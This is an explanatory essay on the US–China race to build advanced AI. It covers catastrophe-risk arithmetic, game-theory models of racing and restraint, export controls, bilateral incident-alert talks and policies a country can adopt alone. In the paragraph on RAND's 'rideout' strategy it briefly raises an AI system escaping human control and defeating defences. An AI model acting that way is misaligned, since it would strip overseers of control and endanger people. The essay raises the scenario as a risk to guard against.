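American companies build the most capable models, so they may be a larger source of risk than their Chinese rivals, although people who argue against slowing down often assume that most of the danger comes from the rival. In an invented example, American developers have an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese developers have a 2% chance, for a total of about 10%. An American law that halved the American risk would reduce the total to about 6%, and the Chinese risk would have to triple to cancel that benefit.

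Whether China would take more risks may depend on how close it got to the United States. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of countries deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a trailing country often holds back unless it catches up with the leader. It holds back when the two countries are only moderately hostile or when it is not very capable. Under those conditions, an American rule that preserved the lead would be safer than one that let China catch up.

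*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. A race could also lead to war. If a government feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might strike first in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligent AI from finding these weapons, but the fear alone might start a war.

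### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. If the AI race worked like this, neither country could trust the other to keep an unenforced promise to pause.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. A country gets 10 if it wins safely and −10 if its rival does. Each country loses 90 in a catastrophe, and each gets zero if both pause. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The table shows country A's average result for two levels of risk.

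| Country A | Country B | A's result if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | A's result if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Pauses | Builds | −14 | −26 |
| Builds | Builds | −4.5 | −18 |

At a 5% risk, A does better by building whether B builds or pauses, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, A prefers to pause if B pauses and to build if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The game changes from one to the other at a risk of 10%, where the average gain from winning alone equals the average loss from catastrophe. If the loss from a catastrophe were only 10, the game would change at 50%.

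*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

In a stag hunt, neither country gains by breaking an agreement, but each has to be confident that the other is keeping it. They also have to agree about the danger. If country A thinks the risk is 20% and country B thinks it is 5%, B will build regardless of what A does, so A will build too. Convincing evidence that the risk was high could therefore make an agreement possible.

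Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about a race that has already started. In the winner-takes-all version of Tan's model, the average results are

First to deploy: πV − (1−π)D − I

Second: −(1−π)D

Here π is the probability that the AI is safe, V is the value of winning, D is each country's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deploying. That loss is the same in both lines, so being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

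Suppose π is 50%, V is 100, D is 200 and I is 10. The first country to deploy gets −60 on average and the second gets −100. A country that is sure its rival is about to deploy will therefore try to deploy first, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because it lowers the expected payoff from deploying without changing the advantage of being first.

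This result depends on the rival being certain to deploy at the same level of risk. If the rival might wait, both countries could wait and each get a payoff of zero, so the harm from a catastrophe would again be a reason to hold back. Tan and RAND therefore disagree mainly about whether governments can still choose not to race.

A country that believes its rival is careless has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the advantage of deploying first rises from 40 to 60. If each country considers itself the more careful one, both will speed up.

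Tan suggests promising the loser a share of the prize. In this example, the loser would need about 48% to remove the incentive to deploy too early. A government might doubt that a rival with superintelligence would keep such a promise.

### What rivals know about each other

Governments can also race because they overestimate their rivals. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

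Better information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two countries that can each improve their chance of winning by giving up some safety. "Enmity" measures how much a country minds losing to a rival that succeeds safely. At an enmity of 0.9, such a loss is worth a tenth as much as a win.

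Suppose both countries know each other's capabilities and even a tiny lead in performance guarantees victory. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is then its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to 100%. A lead of 1 just offsets the performance lost to complete safety. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe without losing the race. With a lead of 0.45 it has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and with a lead of 0.09 only a 10% chance.

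Knowing the gap therefore eases the pressure to race when countries are far apart and adds to it when they are close. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In one of their examples, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

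The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind, and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, made it public that the two rivals were close, which started the space race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

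Small leads in AI may matter more as AI takes over research, because the leader could use its better models to pull further ahead. Information that calms a race now could make it more dangerous later. Tan expects inspections to have the same effect. They would reassure a leader while its rival was far behind, but near the end of the race, a country that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

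### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, controls like these could reduce the risk by widening the gap between the two countries, or increase it by making them more hostile. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China.

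In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but that foreigners could still use models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The rules might therefore do little to stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading, although the commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse.

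China's security assessments for public chatbots show that a country can regulate AI and still compete near the frontier. But those assessments mostly concern prohibited content, so they are weak evidence of how limiting dangerous capabilities would affect a country's ability to compete.

### What the United States and China are discussing

In September 2026 the United States proposed to China that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls were not part of the talks. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China said in its account of the talks that the two sides can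 work together to prevent AI misuse, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Warnings and test methods are a sensible place to start, because governments can share them without revealing who is ahead. But a week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

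None of these plans would limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Agreements on limits can take much longer than agreements to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their crisis hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

The United Nations is moving slowly too. All 193 member states could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. In consultations beforehand, governments gave top priority to building countries' ability to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Meanwhile, 29 countries have signed an agreement to create a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization,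 and the United States has recruited 24 signatories to Pax Silica, its initiative on chips, AI and mineral supplies.

### What a country can do alone

Many safety policies would be useful even if these talks failed.

| Policy | What it achieves if rivals do nothing | What foreign cooperation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Funding safety research | Makes the country's own models safer, and rivals' models too if they use the results | Shared costs and more researchers |
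| Protecting models from theft | Preserves the lead and keeps dangerous models away from criminals | Help with catching thieves abroad |
| Testing models at home | Finds some dangers before they cause harm | Better tests and earlier warnings |
| Preparing for attacks and accidents | Limits the damage from any country's AI | Faster warnings |
| Controlling chip exports | Slows rivals if they can't buy or make good substitutes | Stops other suppliers from filling the gap |
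| Restricting open-weight models | Stops releases by the country's own developers | Most of the benefit, since people can download foreign models |
| A long pause | Reduces the danger from the country's own models but may give up its lead | Most of the benefit |

Chip controls depend more on cooperation from allies than from China, because Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies make much of the equipment and many of the chips. Protecting models from theft helps the United States keep its lead while adopting other rules, since a spy who copied a frontier model could erase months of that lead in a day.

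In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whichever way the AI race goes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This strategy avoids the problem of foreign competition, but it would offer little protection against an AI system that escaped human control and could defeat those defences.

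A 30-day review before public release only slightly reduces a country's lead if developers can keep using the model internally. If the review also covered internal use, each generation of models might add a month's delay, and after several generations the total could erase a lead of several months. Officials would need to compare the total delay with the lead and shorten the reviews if the lead was disappearing.

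A speed limit could work in a similar way, by binding American developers only while they remained a set distance ahead. The United States could then slow down without promising to let China overtake it, and China would have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough. But officials would have to measure the capabilities of Chinese models that they might never have seen. The limit would also stop applying just as the two countries drew level, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the race to be most dangerous. The United States would need an agreement with China to keep a limit in place then.
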